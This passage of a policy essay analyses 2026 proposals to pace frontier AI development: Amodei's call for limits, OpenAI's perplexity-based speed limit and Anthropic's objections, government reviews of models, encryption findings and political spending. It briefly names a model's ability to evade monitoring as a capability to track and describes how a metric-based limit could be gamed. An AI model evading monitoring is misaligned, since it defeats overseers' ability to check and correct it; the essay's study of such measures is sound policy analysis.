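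Karpf (2026) offers a less flattering explanation in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei published his essay. It was preparing to sell shares to the public and had told investors about a possible market of $30 trillion. A limit that froze the companies in their current order would suit the leader well. However, Karpf notes that Sam Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably, although their companies had less to gain from such a limit.

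In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) admits that being ahead speeds up the whole field, and says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. The best test would be whether he still wanted limits if Anthropic fell behind. It would also help to know how much revenue the company gave up, and whether it expected that loss at the time.

Whatever his motive, Amodei isn't trying to preserve the present economy. He calls a complete stop "infeasible and undesirable" and hopes AI will cure most major diseases within five to ten years, but he argues that an extra year or two for safety research would greatly reduce the risk. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that he also wants regulators to approve drugs discovered by AI more quickly. An owner who wanted the old economy to last probably wouldn't ask for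 that, although an AI company might well profit from faster approval.

### Agreeing on a speed limit

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which proposed a way to measure the speed of progress (Pachocki, 2026). It gave figures for OpenAI's pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training, with a lower loss being better. Pachocki suggested that developers commit to common limits, based on this and other measurements, until they could understand and monitor AI well enough to go further.

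Pachocki acknowledged that the figures would give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thanked the company for publishing them "at a real cost to itself". Because OpenAI disclosed something useful to its competitors, the proposal is better evidence of good faith than an essay that gives nothing away. Two weeks later, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's figures in return. Rivals that exchange small concessions can build trust before they risk larger ones.

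But Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, doesn't think the loss would work as a limit by itself. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports his objections in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). The loss doesn't measure what a model learns in the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, when it practises tasks and receives rewards. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 but scored 137 for general capability, compared with 149 for o3. A limit on the loss could therefore have stopped GPT-4.5, the weaker model, first.

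Such a limit could also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce AI that departs from what people intended. He would also track a model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) mentions another loophole: companies could spend the waiting time finding better ways to train models.

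Breaches could also be hard to recognise. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes a hypothetical model that is very capable but never uses the letter Z. It would score as infinitely bad on Pachocki's measure, because it would give zero probability to every word containing a Z. Auditors would easily spot this trick but might miss subtler ones, and in some cases nobody could be sure whether a change in training was cheating.

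Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal, although they would prefer one that also limited research into better training methods. Without that limit, companies would accumulate discoveries they weren't allowed to use, and a company that broke the agreement could very quickly reach the level it would have reached without it. In the repeated game, this raises the reward for pressing ahead alone, so the agreement could become more fragile the longer it lasted. If the reward rose from 5 to 8, the weight on next year would have to be at least 0.91 instead of 0.8, and the agreement would fail at a hazard of about 4%.

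The companies would also have to agree on what to measure. Altman has described three pacing proposals to OpenAI's staff, according to The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem*. The article predicted that OpenAI would discover how hard it is to get every leading developer to accept one. Kaplan's objections are reasonable on safety grounds. But a company could also prefer whichever measure slowed its competitors most, so it would be worth checking how each proposed limit would affect the company proposing it.

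American AI companies that trusted each other completely might still keep going, because an agreement among them to stop wouldn't bind companies elsewhere. Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight model, from the Chinese company Z.ai, is 6 to 7 months behind the leading closed models in cybersecurity. If the gap is similar in other fields and Z.ai keeps up its pace, American companies that stopped for a year would lose their lead. Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in AI and shouldn't make it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up.

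### When the government applies the brakes

A government can change the payoffs so that restraint doesn't depend on trust. In the first table, a penalty of more than 2.5 points for pressing ahead would make holding back the better choice whatever the rival did. A greedy developer that preferred a slower race might therefore ask for a law restricting itself, provided the law also restricted its rivals.

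The American government has already slowed some AI work, though largely in secret. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the National Security Agency (NSA) examines models before release and occasionally delays them. The administration has rejected or pulled back several models. VandeHei couldn't establish why the administration keeps these reviews quiet.

Publicly, the government has been much less strict. In September 2026 several AI companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* says the accord involves internal controls, independent audits and oversight by company boards, and that the White House was considering whether to give it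 legal force.

The secret reviews could be meant to prevent attacks or to give American agencies early use of the best models. Officials concerned with safety would hold back the most dangerous models, whoever makes them, until the companies fix the problem. Officials seeking an advantage might let agencies use a model in their own operations while keeping it from everyone else. If officials wanted to preserve the present economy, they would delay models that threaten jobs or established firms but pose little danger to security. Outsiders can't check any of this until the government publishes its decisions and the reasons for them.

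More is known about the NSA's concerns over encryption, the mathematics that protects bank transfers and private messages. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the government that their AI was progressing towards breaking it faster than anyone had expected. VandeHei reports that the administration asked the companies to pause the work, partly because officials feared that China could steal the results. It isn't clear whether all three agreed. Barrett (2026) reports in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* that the NSA disputes this account.

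In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet, and that these posed no immediate threat to the public. They defended the research by arguing that finding weaknesses early gives people time to fix them, and warned that "American labs are not the only research labs". 吕 (2026) reports in *OpenAI与Anthropic就密码学领域最新进展发表联合声明* that they had restricted access to the findings and were not disclosing their methods.

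The NSA publicly told organisations to move to newer encryption that doesn't have these weaknesses, even though an agency that reads other countries' messages could gain from keeping them secret. The move will eventually make the weaknesses less useful for spying, so the warning is fairly good evidence that the NSA wanted to reduce the danger. The secrecy about methods fits both that motive and a wish for advantage, since a thief and a foreign government could use the same details. If officials had delayed the warning to exploit the weaknesses first, that would suggest they wanted an advantage. Knowing when the weaknesses were discovered would help to settle the question.

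Protecting banks preserves part of the present economy, but it would be odd to call this greed, because almost everyone with a bank account benefits. Restraint is also unusually easy in this case. A company can't openly sell a way to break into banks, so it loses much less money by pausing this research than by pausing work on a better coding assistant.

### Political money and proposed bans

AI companies and their investors have spent heavily on opposing sides of the political debate over AI rules. The political group Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million, and its early backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It supports candidates who favour light national rules for AI over separate rules in each state. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which backs candidates who want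 stronger safeguards.

Spending money to fight regulation is hard to explain as an attempt to delay the transition. The backers could sincerely believe that AI will do more good than harm, fear China, or want profit. If a backer would accept strict rules as long as China adopted them too, that would suggest the motive was fear of China.

Anthropic's donation is more ambiguous, since large companies can use costly rules to keep out small ones. But the California safety law that Amodei supported puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, including Anthropic, so it would be a poor way to protect the company from start-ups.

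Someone who supports a pause may still race. In March 2023 Elon Musk signed an open letter that asked developers to pause the training of the most powerful models for at least six months. That July he announced his own AI company, xAI. He may have wanted rivals to stop while he caught up, or he may have sincerely preferred a pause and decided to compete when it didn't happen. Offering to delay xAI if the others stopped would have been good evidence that he was sincere. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because researchers couldn't have learned much about the dangers of later models from the weak ones available then.

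In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, the non-profit that published the 2023 letter, released a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could build it safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing so. Someone who signed only because they feared disaster should be willing to lift the ban once the evidence of safety was good enough.

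The owner of a staffing agency could sign the same statement for selfish reasons, because its conditions might take decades to meet. His motive would become clearer if they were met, because he might then demand another study or claim that the public needed more time to think. He would have little reason to oppose an exception to the ban for AI that cures diseases, since his temps don't do that work, but he might object strongly to one for AI that answers telephones.
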